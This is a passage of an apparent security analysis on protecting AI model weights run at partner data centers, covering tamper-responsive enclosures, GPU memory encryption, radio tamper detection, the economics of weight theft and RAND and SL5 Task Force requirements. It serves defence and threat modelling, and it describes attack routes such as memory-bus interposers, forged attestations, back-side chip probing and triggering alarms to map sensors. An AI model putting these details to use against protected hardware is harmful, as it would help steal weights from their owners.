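Cutting the power also clears memory, but not immediately, and the data lasts longer when the memory is cold. The operator of a partner site supplies the coolant, so it could chill the GPU before switching it off. A protected GPU would therefore need a low-temperature alarm, like the one in the 4770.

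A better solution is to copy the 4770's design and encrypt the weights in HBM under a key that never leaves the GPU die. Hopper leaves HBM unencrypted. An alarm would then have to erase only the key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11 percent of its computing power. They assume 75 operations per byte and call the result an order-of-magnitude estimate. Dedicated encryption circuits would leave the GPU's processors free but take up space on the chip. Small portions of the weights would still be unencrypted inside the die while the GPU used them.

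An alarm would also have to erase the GPU's identity key. The 4770 keeps its master key in battery-backed memory that it can clear, but the GPU's fuses hold their secret even without power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that tampering should wipe the private key a chip uses to sign its claims, and optionally blow enough fuses to disable the chip permanently. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests deleting a key the GPU needs to start up.

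The chip's designer would have to build in most of these changes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take one to four years across the leading accelerators. Their estimate rises to 3.7 to 7.9 years when it includes the time for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier AI work.

### Sensors inside the package

An enclosure could be as small as the GPU package. Petrie and Aarne expect that attacking the chip's logic would then require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits under a microscope. The manufacturer could also add the protection before many people have handled the chip.

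The mesh would have to lie between the GPU and its cooler, where almost all the heat flows. If it were printed on ordinary plastic film 0.05 millimeters thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter per degree, a 1,200-watt GPU with 16 square centimeters of silicon would run roughly 190°C hotter. A ceramic such as aluminum nitride, at the same thickness, would add less than one degree. Package sensors are therefore possible in principle, but a manufacturer can't wrap a GPU in the film that suits a low-power HSM.

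The mesh also has to cover the back of the chip. Helfmeier and colleagues got around a chip's tamper detection by probing it from the back, according to the survey of known attacks in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021). Manufacturers mount GPU dies face down, so the back of the silicon is the side under the cooler. A mesh in the chip's top wiring layers would face the circuit board and leave the back exposed.

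Even a perfect package would leave the server's memory modules open to an interposer, so package sensors work best with a single-TEE design.

### Sealing a whole server

A larger enclosure could protect the CPU, its memory modules and the GPUs together. An attacker using any of the published memory-bus interposers would then have to get past the seal first. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries of every size, from one chip to an entire data center, and expect larger ones to be quicker to develop because they need less integration with a particular chip. But one successful break-in to a larger enclosure exposes more GPUs, and its larger surface leaves more room for mistakes.

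FlexHEG's first project is a tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators, which Petrie and Aarne think two to ten person-years of work could produce. It might combine seals and cameras with techniques from nuclear material monitoring. Detecting tampering afterwards may be enough for FlexHEG's purpose, because a developer that wanted to cheat would have to tamper with many chips. But someone stealing weights needs to open only one chip, and may have the model before an inspector finds the broken seal. Protecting weights therefore requires the tamper-responsive version, which Petrie and Aarne make a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it commercially.

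That version could use a mesh around the server, but large meshes are brittle and hard to manufacture. Staat and colleagues tested radio waves as an alternative. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The signal reflects off everything in the case, so a new object changes the received signal. They recorded the normal signal inside a running Dell server, discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that varied most, and had a robot push a needle one millimeter thick through holes in the lid to a depth of 40 millimeters. Over ten days, while the server's workload varied, they detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5, they detected it at 90 to 108.

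The result is promising but incomplete. Staat and colleagues left about 50 of the 170 usable holes out of the ten-day test because the radio barely covered those areas. If the system had missed the needle at all of them, it would have detected it at about two-thirds of the usable holes. The underside of the circuit board was probably exposed as well. Staat and colleagues also set the alarm threshold after the test, at a level that would have produced no false alarms, so the test does not show how often a threshold chosen in advance would cause them. They did not try a plastic probe carrying a very thin wire, which they acknowledge might be harder to detect.

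Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, showed how much a single fan can disrupt radio-based tamper detection. They tried to detect a needle 0.3 millimeters thick at 250 positions in a desktop computer, using a narrow radio band to avoid interfering with other services. They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors whose settings change how the waves travel, and compared random settings with ones tuned to cancel out the fan's effect.

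| Conditions | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off, random settings | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, random settings, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, random settings, threshold raised for the fan | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, tuned settings, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, tuned settings, threshold raised for the fan | 0% | 23% |

The tuned panel made a large difference, but a system that misses one probe in five cannot by itself guard a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a 2.4 percent false alarm rate is far too high, because at one measurement per second it would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day. A wider band helps. In another test, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues used a seven-gigahertz band and missed no needles.

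Neither team protected a working AI server. A liquid-cooled rack has fewer fans, which should make radio monitoring easier, but moving coolant and much larger power swings could also disturb the signal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited and lists its use on state-of-the-art AI hardware as an open problem.

### Attacks on tamper-protected devices

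In 2021 Staat and colleagues knew of no public, successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art HSM. Petrie and Aarne write that nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices. The lack of public attacks is encouraging, since these devices protect valuable secrets and the first Level 4 product is more than 20 years old. But manufacturers keep their designs secret, few academics work on the subject, and a state that had learned to open an HSM would not announce it.

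Simpler devices have failed even when certified. In 2008 Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, at Cambridge University, attacked two certified shop card terminals. Both had tamper sensors that did not cover every path to the data. On one terminal, a bent paperclip pushed through a hole could reach the line that carried card details and PINs. An AI server with a strong mesh could have the same weakness at a cable connector or a cooling port.

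An attacker can also extract keys through software, without opening the enclosure. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, did this to an IBM 4758 by sending a particular series of commands to its banking software. The mesh detected nothing because they never touched it. A server that runs a large model has far more software than an HSM, and sealing it would not make up for a flaw in its firmware.

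### Coolant, cables and power

A sealed rack must release a lot of heat. Removing 86 kilowatts with water that warms by 10°C takes about two liters per second, which requires a pipe a few centimeters wide. If that pipe led straight to the electronics, an attacker could try to pass a tool through it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the coolant that touches the chips in a closed loop inside the enclosure. A heat exchanger at the boundary would pass the heat to the building's water without letting the two liquids mix. An air-cooled server needs openings, which a designer could fill with metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path into the enclosure. Both ideas are plausible, but Petrie and Aarne report no test of either.

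Cables are easier to deal with where they carry only encrypted data, so the boundary should sit where the data crossing it is encrypted. A boundary around a whole NVL72 rack keeps the NVLink cables between its trays inside, while a boundary around each tray leaves those cables outside, where they need NVLink encryption.

Power cables are harder to protect, because the operator can measure the server's power draw or disturb the voltage. The 4770 treats an unusual voltage as a possible attack. A GPU's power use varies sharply in normal operation, so a rack would need good filtering before its sensors could distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in load.

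### False alarms

An alarm that destroys hardware must very rarely go off by mistake. Suppose an owner has 1,000 sealed servers and each gives one false alarm every ten years, for a total of 100 a year. If each alarm permanently disabled eight GPUs at $30,000 apiece, the owner would lose $24 million in GPUs a year.

Model weights allow a gentler response because the GPU holds only a copy. After a suspicious reading, the server could erase the weights and its temporary keys, and the owner could send the weights again after checking the machine. The server would destroy its identity key only after strong evidence of a break-in. IBM's soft and hard alarms work similarly, although the 4770 keeps its secrets during a soft alarm.

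However, a gentle response also lets an operator set off repeated alarms, call each one a fault, and gradually learn what the sensors miss. An owner could prevent this by refusing to send the weights back to a server that has had more than one or two unexplained alarms. Petrie and Aarne also recommend that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that someone can investigate when the signals stop. An operator could block these signals, but could not forge them after an alarm if the alarm had destroyed the signing key.

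The alarm needs power at all times, including during shipping and outages. A physically unclonable function can avoid the need for a battery by deriving a key from the physical properties of the mesh. Damage to the mesh changes the key, so the server can no longer decrypt its own secrets. However, deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, and the method doesn't clear weights already in memory. It is best suited to a server in transit, with active sensors protecting the server once it is running.

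### Repairs inside the seal

The IBM 4770 has no maintenance role, meaning that IBM provides no way to open the card and repair it. Large GPU systems need frequent maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it attributed 220 interruptions in 54 days to faulty GPUs or their memory. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have six or seven such interruptions a year.

A restart clears some faults, so not every interruption means a dead GPU. If a third of interruptions did, the rack would lose about two GPUs a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that AI accelerators have a working life of around three years, so an owner who never wanted to open the rack would need six or seven spares inside it. Those spares would make up about 9 percent of the total, which is affordable. Petrie and Aarne also favor spares and expect them to work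 well in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches. In Google's TPU networks, which link chips in a grid, one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

Spare GPUs don't help when a shared pump or switch fails, so a designer would want to keep pumps and power supplies outside the seal. Someone will eventually have to open the rack to repair the parts that remain inside. Staat and colleagues see an advantage over meshes for radio monitoring here, because a technician can close the case and record a new normal signal, whereas a cut mesh is ruined. But if the operator's own technician made the recording, the operator could install an interposer first, so that the new normal signal included its effect.

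The owner's staff would have to attend every resealing unless the owner shipped failed servers to its own workshop. For shipping, sealing each server is better than sealing the whole rack, because a rack is heavy and its failure takes all 72 GPUs out of service.

Sealed servers could rule out quick attacks by technicians and make laboratory attacks by an operator much harder, though a laboratory could still practice on identical enclosures. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost to open.

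## Whether stealing weights is worth the cost of a physical attack

A vendor can reasonably exclude an attack on a protected machine if it costs more than anyone could gain from it. Nobody would spend $10 million to read a clinic's appointment list, for example. But frontier model weights may be worth more than the attack costs.

A simple inequality captures the disagreement. A physical attack pays when

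p × V > C + d × L

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and V is the value of the weights to the thief, minus the cost of running the model. C is the cost of the attack, which the thief pays whether or not it succeeds. d is the chance that someone detects the attack and traces it to the thief, and L is the thief's loss if that happens.

Dividing by p gives the break-even value of V, (C + d × L) / p. If an attack costs $2 million, has a 10 percent chance of success and carries no risk of detection, it pays only if the weights are worth more than $20 million to the thief. The available figures give only rough ranges for these terms, and V is the hardest to estimate.

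### What a frontier model is worth to a thief

Stealing weights saves a thief the cost of developing the model only if they would otherwise have trained a similar one, which a criminal group would not. Still, people often value weights by that cost. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, Nevo said that a thief bypasses at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included.

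The cost of training an equivalent model also falls quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued and computing prices stayed the same, matching a $200 million training run would take about $71 million of computing after one year and $25 million after two. Only a developer who knew the better methods would save that much.

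Revenue is an even worse guide to what stolen weights are worth. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. Anthropic must pay for servers and staff out of that revenue, and its customers are also buying a reliable service that they may legally use. A thief who openly sold access to a stolen model would reveal the theft. Cloutier and colleagues also judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

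A state may value weights for benefits that have no market price. It could use the model for intelligence or weapons research without a foreign company monitoring its requests or cutting off its access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, which could help the state train its own models.

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a state might pay a thief $100 million or more, but doubts that stolen weights have much financial value if open models are only a couple of months behind. This suggests valuing the weights by how much better the stolen model is than the best one the thief could get without stealing, rather than by development cost or revenue.

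A criminal could also demand a ransom from the owner. The owner could never confirm that the thief had deleted every copy, which would limit what it was willing to pay.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's capability index was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

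Suppose a stolen model is worth $50 million a month more to a thief than the best free model, an invented figure, until a free model matches it. If that happens four months after release, the weights are worth $200 million on the day of release, $100 million two months later and nothing after four months. A late theft may therefore not be worth the trouble.

For some uses, four months may understate how far behind open models are. Interconnects says the gap on the same index has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It also warns that the index tests models in simple setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly.

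The gap also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, the capabilities a state planning to use the model for hacking would care about most. With a seven-month lead, the weights in the example would be worth $350 million on release and $250 million two months later.

Weights lose value between the model's release and their theft, but slow laboratory work done before the release does not reduce their value. An operator can spend a year developing an attack on its own servers before the model exists, then use it in the week the weights arrive.

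Some thieves would hardly care how old the stolen model was. Nevo is most concerned about people using a model to do something terrible, and a better model elsewhere would not make the stolen one less dangerous. An attacker might also want the weights to search privately for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. Those prompts would be useful as long as the owner kept serving that model.

Nevo also said in 2024 that stolen weights might put a thief years ahead of where they would otherwise be. That estimate now looks too high for a state that can download an open model four to seven months behind the frontier, though it could still be right for a capability that open models lack.

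### What an attack costs

The equipment for the published memory-bus attacks costs under $1,000. The price of an interposer is a poor estimate of the cost of a theft, though, because an attacker also needs specialists, hardware to practice on and access to the right machine.

The table compares two attacks by an operator that already owns the servers. In one, the operator steals a CPU's signing key through the memory bus and forges an attestation. In the other, it opens GPU packages to read the HBM. The estimates assume that a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, and a GPU costs $35,000. The staff numbers, laboratory costs and losses are guesses.

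| Cost | Forging an attestation | Reading HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | $1 million for laboratory tools |
| Staff | Three specialists for six months, $450,000 | Ten specialists for a year, $3 million |
| Failed attempts | Damaged processors and memory, $50,000 | 30 ruined GPUs, about $1 million |
| Access | None beyond the operator's own staff | None beyond the operator's own staff |
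| Total | About $500,000 | About $5 million |

A state that already has a laboratory would pay less. RAND judges that skilled state actors can defeat physical hardware security, but that probably only large organizations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the skill to do so. A criminal group might carry out the memory-bus attack with published designs, but would probably have to hire a whole laboratory's staff to attack the HBM.

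An outsider also has to pay for access. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to enter an easily accessible site, at almost no risk to themselves. Hiring someone would be harder at a guarded data center, where the attacker needs a technician willing to spend time with a particular server.

Criminals have raided data centers to steal things worth much less than model weights. RAND cites a break-in at a Chicago data center, the fourth there in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. Eight Blackwell GPUs cost $240,000 to $320,000 new, so a criminal who reached a server could make good money selling its chips without defeating any encryption.

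The thief then has to run the model. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000 and a trillion under $5 million. A small group with a narrow purpose could afford that, but a state supplying a whole economy would need far more chips. Those may be scarce, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. However, a thief who would otherwise run an open model of similar size needs those chips anyway, so they add little to the cost of stealing.

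The consequences of being caught vary even more. A bribed technician risks prison, whereas the state that paid the bribe risks sanctions or a diplomatic dispute. The state may avoid both if investigators can't identify it. An operator risks losing its customers, unless a secret government order gives it an excuse.

### One package or the whole model

The two attacks also yield different amounts of the model. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, so its weights take up one terabyte. Split evenly across eight GPUs, that is 125 gigabytes per GPU, which fits in a Blackwell package's roughly 180 gigabytes of memory. A laboratory that reads the memory of one package gets an eighth of the weights.

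An eighth of the weights is probably useless for running the model. Operators often split every layer across the GPUs, so each package holds only an eighth of each layer. If each GPU instead holds whole layers, the thief gets some complete layers but lacks the others. RAND treats the usefulness of partial weights as an open question. A fragment might reveal something about the model's design even if it could not generate text.

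The laboratory could get the other seven-eighths by preparing all eight packages before the weights arrive. If each preparation works half the time, the chance that the first eight all work is 1 in 256. On average, the laboratory would need 16 packages to get eight that work, which would cost $480,000 to $640,000.

The attacker might instead prepare one GPU and move it through all eight positions in the server, restarting the model each time to receive a different eighth of it. The model's owner could prevent this by always sending the same part of the model to the same GPU, and should question eight restarts in any case.

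The laboratory would also have to work out what it had recorded. A reply to the forum question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that a weights file lists the model's blocks of numbers with their sizes and probably their names. Some files also contain details of the architecture. Someone reading the wires to a memory stack would see the numbers without those labels.

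A forged attestation avoids all of this because it lets the operator decrypt the whole terabyte, including the labels. In the estimates above, forging one costs a tenth as much as reading the HBM.

The larger the model, the more an attacker gains by forging an attestation instead of reading the memory inside one package. Tunguz, an investor, lists the open-weight Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a closed model of that size would fill at least 16 Blackwell packages. Reading one package would therefore yield no more than about a sixteenth of the weights, while an attestation forged through an attack on the memory bus would still yield all of them. This makes the economic case for leaving package attacks out of the threat model much stronger than the case for leaving out memory bus attacks.

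### Cheaper ways to get a model

Even a profitable physical attack is a poor choice if another method costs less or achieves more. Physical attacks matter most when software intrusion, bribery and copying a model through its outputs have become expensive or cannot get the attacker what they want.

**Software intrusion.** RAND reports that a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An attacker may need several. Operation Triangulation, which spied on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky, used four. At those prices, four would cost between $40,000 and $10 million, a range that includes the costs of both physical attacks in the table. But a software attacker may be able to reuse the flaws against several companies.

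The software that runs AI models has also had serious weaknesses. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read another's leftover data from GPU memory, possibly including weights.

A remote thief still has to move a terabyte out without anyone noticing, which takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. A limit of one megabit per second would stretch the transfer to about 93 days. This would be a strong defense against a hacker, but it would do nothing against an operator who already had the encrypted file and needed only a key of a few dozen bytes.

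An attacker can also recruit someone who works for the model's owner, for example with a bribe. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They were assessing the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, rather than its weights. For a state with its own chips and researchers, those techniques may be more useful than the weights, because a person can pass them on in conversation and they may still be useful after the model is out of date.

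According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, people familiar with OpenAI said anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. The newspaper also reports that the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI company. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states. A person familiar with the matter said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, which should make insider attacks harder.

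Some leaks cost almost nothing. Nevo recounts the Mistral leak of January 2024, which the company's chief executive blamed on an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. Mistral had distributed the model to customers fairly openly, and the employee uploaded it anonymously to a public website. Someone who leaks a model for fun or out of conviction doesn't need it to have resale value.

A competitor can distill a model by sending it many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers, without entering a building or a private network. The result is an imitation rather than a copy, and the competitor has to pay for the queries and the training.

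The method becomes cheaper if the competitor can also see the model's reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let researchers move reasoning traces between models. A model's owner can fix such flaws and ban suspicious accounts, but it cannot stop selling answers without giving up its business.

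Many criminals want to use a model and don't need to own it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that looks for unprotected models online and uses them to plan break-ins, while the hijacking victims pay for the computing. Symantec found the tool with a decoy AI service that received more than 127,000 outside requests. Most were scans, attempts to use stolen access keys and searches for exposed configuration files.

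Criminals who want no supervision can download an open model and remove its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. The owner of a closed model cannot make that harder.

| Route | Rough cost to the attacker | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open model | Only the computing | A model about four to seven months behind |
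| Hijacking someone's access | Very low | Use of a model until the victim notices |
| Distillation | Many queries and a training run | An imitation |
| Bribing the owner's employee | Unknown, sometimes almost nothing | The weights or the techniques behind them |
| Software intrusion | $40,000 to $10 million for four zero-days | All the weights, if the thief can move them out |
| Forged attestation, by the operator | About $500,000 | All the weights |
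| Reading HBM, by the operator | About $5 million | An eighth per package in the example |

### A criminal group and a state

The inequality gives very different results for different attackers. In the table below, the criminal group spends the maximum for an OC3 operation in RAND's classification, and the foreign state spends the maximum for an OC4 operation. The host state, which controls the territory where the data center is located, pays for reading the HBM, the more expensive of the two operator attacks. The probabilities and penalties are invented.

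| Attacker | Cost | Chance of success | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group with a bribed technician | $1 million | 10% | 30% | $5 million | $25 million |
| Foreign state without the operator's help | $10 million | 20% | 30% | $100 million | $200 million |
| Host state with the operator's help | $5 million | 50% | 5% | $100 million | $20 million |

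The criminal group would need a buyer willing to pay more than $25 million for a model that a free one may soon match. It can't advertise the sale, and the most likely buyers are states that have their own spies. The group could sell stolen GPUs more easily, and hijacking access to a model is easier than stealing its weights. Vendors are therefore probably right to exclude physical attacks by ordinary criminals. The case for this exclusion would be weaker if a state had promised to buy the weights in advance, because the criminals would then be working as its contractors.

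In the four-month example, the weights are worth $200 million on release day, which is the foreign state's break-even value, and less on any later day. The state would probably try hacking or bribery first. It might turn to a physical attack if the owner had blocked those methods, or if it wanted a capability that open models lacked.

The host state breaks even if the weights are worth only $20 million, and in the four-month example they are still worth $100 million two months after release. Even if its chance of success fell to 10 percent, it would break even at that value. Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is therefore far from justified for this attacker, unless it has an even cheaper way into the owner's network.

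A government that fears falling behind a rival may spend far more to steal the weights than any buyer would pay for them, so the weakest assumption is that a state weighs the attack as an investor would. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a $5 million attack would be about 0.14% of that.

The thief's gain is also a poor guide to how much the owner should spend on protection. A leaker who publishes the weights may gain nothing, but the owner permanently loses control of the model. If losing the weights would cost the owner $1 billion and using a partner site adds a 1 percent chance of that each year, the site adds $10 million a year in expected losses.

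## Whether inference at a partner's site can reach SL4 or SL5

An owner that wants to reduce those expected losses needs to know how secure a partner site can be. Two documents set out requirements for the top security levels. RAND published benchmarks for all five levels in 2024, as rough guides rather than a certification standard. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force released a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers only the top level. A partner could in principle run a public service at SL5 under RAND's benchmarks, though on hardware that RAND believed nobody had built, while the task force's draft rules out any public service.

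### How RAND treats other companies' data centers

RAND intended its benchmarks for several settings, including one in which a separate organization runs the model on its own premises. The requirements become less compatible with ordinary cloud service as the levels increase.

Keeping weights with a standard cloud provider already meets SL2's requirement for guarded data centers. SL3 requires machines that no other organization shares and a dedicated cloud network, such as AWS GovCloud, which Amazon built for US government work. The AI company or a high-end security firm must handle physical security, rather than the building's owner. RAND probably means an ordinary landlord, since it accepts GovCloud and Amazon secures its own data centers. Someone must also search the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorized devices about once a month, which is too seldom to catch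 a brief interposer attack.

SL4 is much stricter and requires the weights to be in a physically separate setup, with at least a separate room for the owner's hardware. RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't provide this, although a more "boutique" service might. One or two people must not be able to reach the setup without further approval, and phones, laptops and USB sticks must be kept away from it. RAND also bars third parties from both the weights and the setup. Read literally, that rule excludes the operator's technicians, so the owner would need its own locked cage and repair staff.

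RAND also asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would still work after every other layer had failed. A standard partner site may have a fence, guards, cameras, entry logs and a TEE. A hostile operator controls all of these except the TEE, and the TEE alone doesn't stop an attack that uses an interposer on the memory bus. By RAND's definition, the site therefore has no independent layer against a physical attack by its own operator.

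### Three conditions for confidential computing

Confidential computing first appears at SL4, where RAND lists it with the words "when available" and sets three conditions:

1. The TEE protects against physical attacks.
2. A key generated inside the TEE encrypts the weights, and that key exists nowhere else.
3. The TEE runs only code that the owner has specified in advance and that someone has audited and signed. The code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs nothing except the model's response.

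RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not meet the first condition, citing NVIDIA's paper on Hopper. Blackwell servers do not meet it either, because of the vendors' exclusions.

Whether a partner's site can reach SL4 therefore depends heavily on how one reads "when available". RAND added the words because it considered confidential computing on GPUs too immature for production in mid-2024. NVIDIA's customers can use it now, so one could argue that SL4 requires it and that nobody can reach SL4 until a vendor adds physical protection. One could also argue that no available TEE yet meets all three conditions, so an owner may reach SL4 through RAND's other measures.

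The second reading is reasonable for an AI company's own data center, where the company controls the guards, the isolation and the inspections. At a partner site, the operator usually provides these controls, so without a physically protected TEE the owner would have very little protection left. The stricter reading is safer for partner sites because an operator that can physically attack the TEE can get around the other two conditions.

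The usual key broker arrangement doesn't meet the second condition, since the broker also holds the key. To come closer to meeting it, each machine's TEE could create its own key pair, and the owner could send each machine a copy of the weights encrypted for that machine alone. No central server would then hold a key that opens every copy. If a TEE lost its key in a restart, the owner would have to send its copy again. But a forged attestation would defeat this arrangement too, because the owner would encrypt the weights to a key the attacker made.

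Vendors come closest to meeting the third condition. Attestation can show which software is running, and every party can read the source code of the loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Auditing everything else is harder. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software, and it calls GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap in hardware auditing.

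Approved code can also leak data if a hostile host runs it in the wrong order. The SL5 Task Force calls this a composition attack and describes two possible defenses in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The accelerator's firmware could check that tasks run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also doesn't require an owner to trust the CPU. Or developers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that the large ones leak nothing.

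### A sealed device for production at SL5

For SL5, RAND separates production from training and most research, which happen on a completely isolated network. RAND expects every production deployment, including those on another company's premises, to run models in a new kind of device designed like a hardware security module.

The device would hold the weights, not just the key to them, inside its TEE. Its hardware would make it impossible to output the weights, even if signed software contained a mistake. It would also restrict fine-tuning, because a customer free to choose the training settings might extract the weights through repeated requests. A tamperproof enclosure would surround the TEE, and the whole device would sit inside a setup that already meets SL4.

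RAND specifies an enclosure that conforms to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that standard has only four levels. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest. RAND also says that conforming to the standard may not be enough and that owners should ask national security agencies for advice.

In 2024 RAND knew of no such device and left several design questions open, including how to add capacity when demand rises. Letting a device copy its weights to a second device creates a path for the weights to leave the first, and an attacker could try to pass off a fake as the second. An owner could avoid this by loading the weights onto each device at the owner's site before shipping it, but would then have to plan capacity well ahead.

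RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Meeting the SL4 or SL5 benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of security than meeting the SL1 or SL2 benchmark, on which the experts largely agreed.

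### The SL5 Task Force's draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a version 0.1 draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force says many other controls are necessary and new evidence may change the requirements. The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls, and uses the catalog's codes.

| Control | Requirement | Partner site with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs |
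|---|---|---|
| SR-9 | Tamper protection wherever confidential data is in plaintext | No known tamper response around the GPU or its memory |
| SR-9(1) | Anti-tamper measures during chip design, manufacture and integration | Outsiders cannot confirm them |
| SC-8(1) | Encrypted links between accelerators | Blackwell can comply; Hopper cannot |
| SC-49 | The accelerator controls access to its own memory | Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE, according to the task force |
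| SA-4 | Shielded racks for systems that process the weights | The site would need special equipment |
| PE-2(3) | Two specially vetted people present at all times | The operator's technicians would need vetting or an escort |
| SC-7(10) | A physical cap on outbound data | Possible if the model's output is small |
| SC-7 | No external network connections | Impossible for a public service |

SR-9 is broader than the protection that chip makers usually give their keys. It covers any memory that holds the weights in plaintext, and the compute cores, because the weights have to be unencrypted there. But the task force lets each organization choose the mechanism, and says only that the response "may include" erasing sensitive data. An organization could arguably comply by installing sensors that raise an alarm but erase nothing. That would be too weak at a partner site, because a hostile operator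 could ignore the alarm.

Only the chip maker can carry out SR-9(1). The task force wants it because someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every later safeguard. The task force tells AI companies to require such features in purchase contracts before a chip's design goes to the factory. A company that rents GPUs has no purchase contract, and an operator that already owns its GPUs can no longer add the requirement for them. The task force also wants buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, which could reveal memory isolation that doesn't work.

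### Shielded rooms and vetted staff

The task force bases its buildings on ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secret information. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, staff enter through interlocking doors, and wireless devices are banned. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. An attacker can install the DDRop interposer in minutes, so even a five-minute response might come too late.

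Shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off, which an eavesdropper might use to reconstruct data. The racks that process weights need 100 decibels of attenuation, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The shielding would also weaken the signal from a transmitter that a technician had planted inside. Filters on the power supply stop outsiders from learning anything by measuring the current. At a partner site, the operator supplies the power, so the filters would have to be inside the area the owner controls.

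Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present. Everyone else, including a vendor's technician, must be escorted continuously by someone with that clearance. Candidates fill in a form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and investigators interview them and their references. The task force concedes that private vetting may be too weak against states, and it has not settled how to screen non-US citizens or staff at international offices to an equivalent standard. Both problems would be worse at an overseas partner site that relied on local technicians.

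The AI company's chief security officer or a site security manager certifies that a facility complies. The task force lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. If the site manager worked for the operator, the operator would be certifying its own compliance.

### Why a public service cannot comply

The draft requires a network with no publicly accessible systems and no connection to outside networks, so a customer's prompt cannot reach the model. Even if a vendor built a TEE that no state could break into, a public service running on it would still not meet the draft's requirements.

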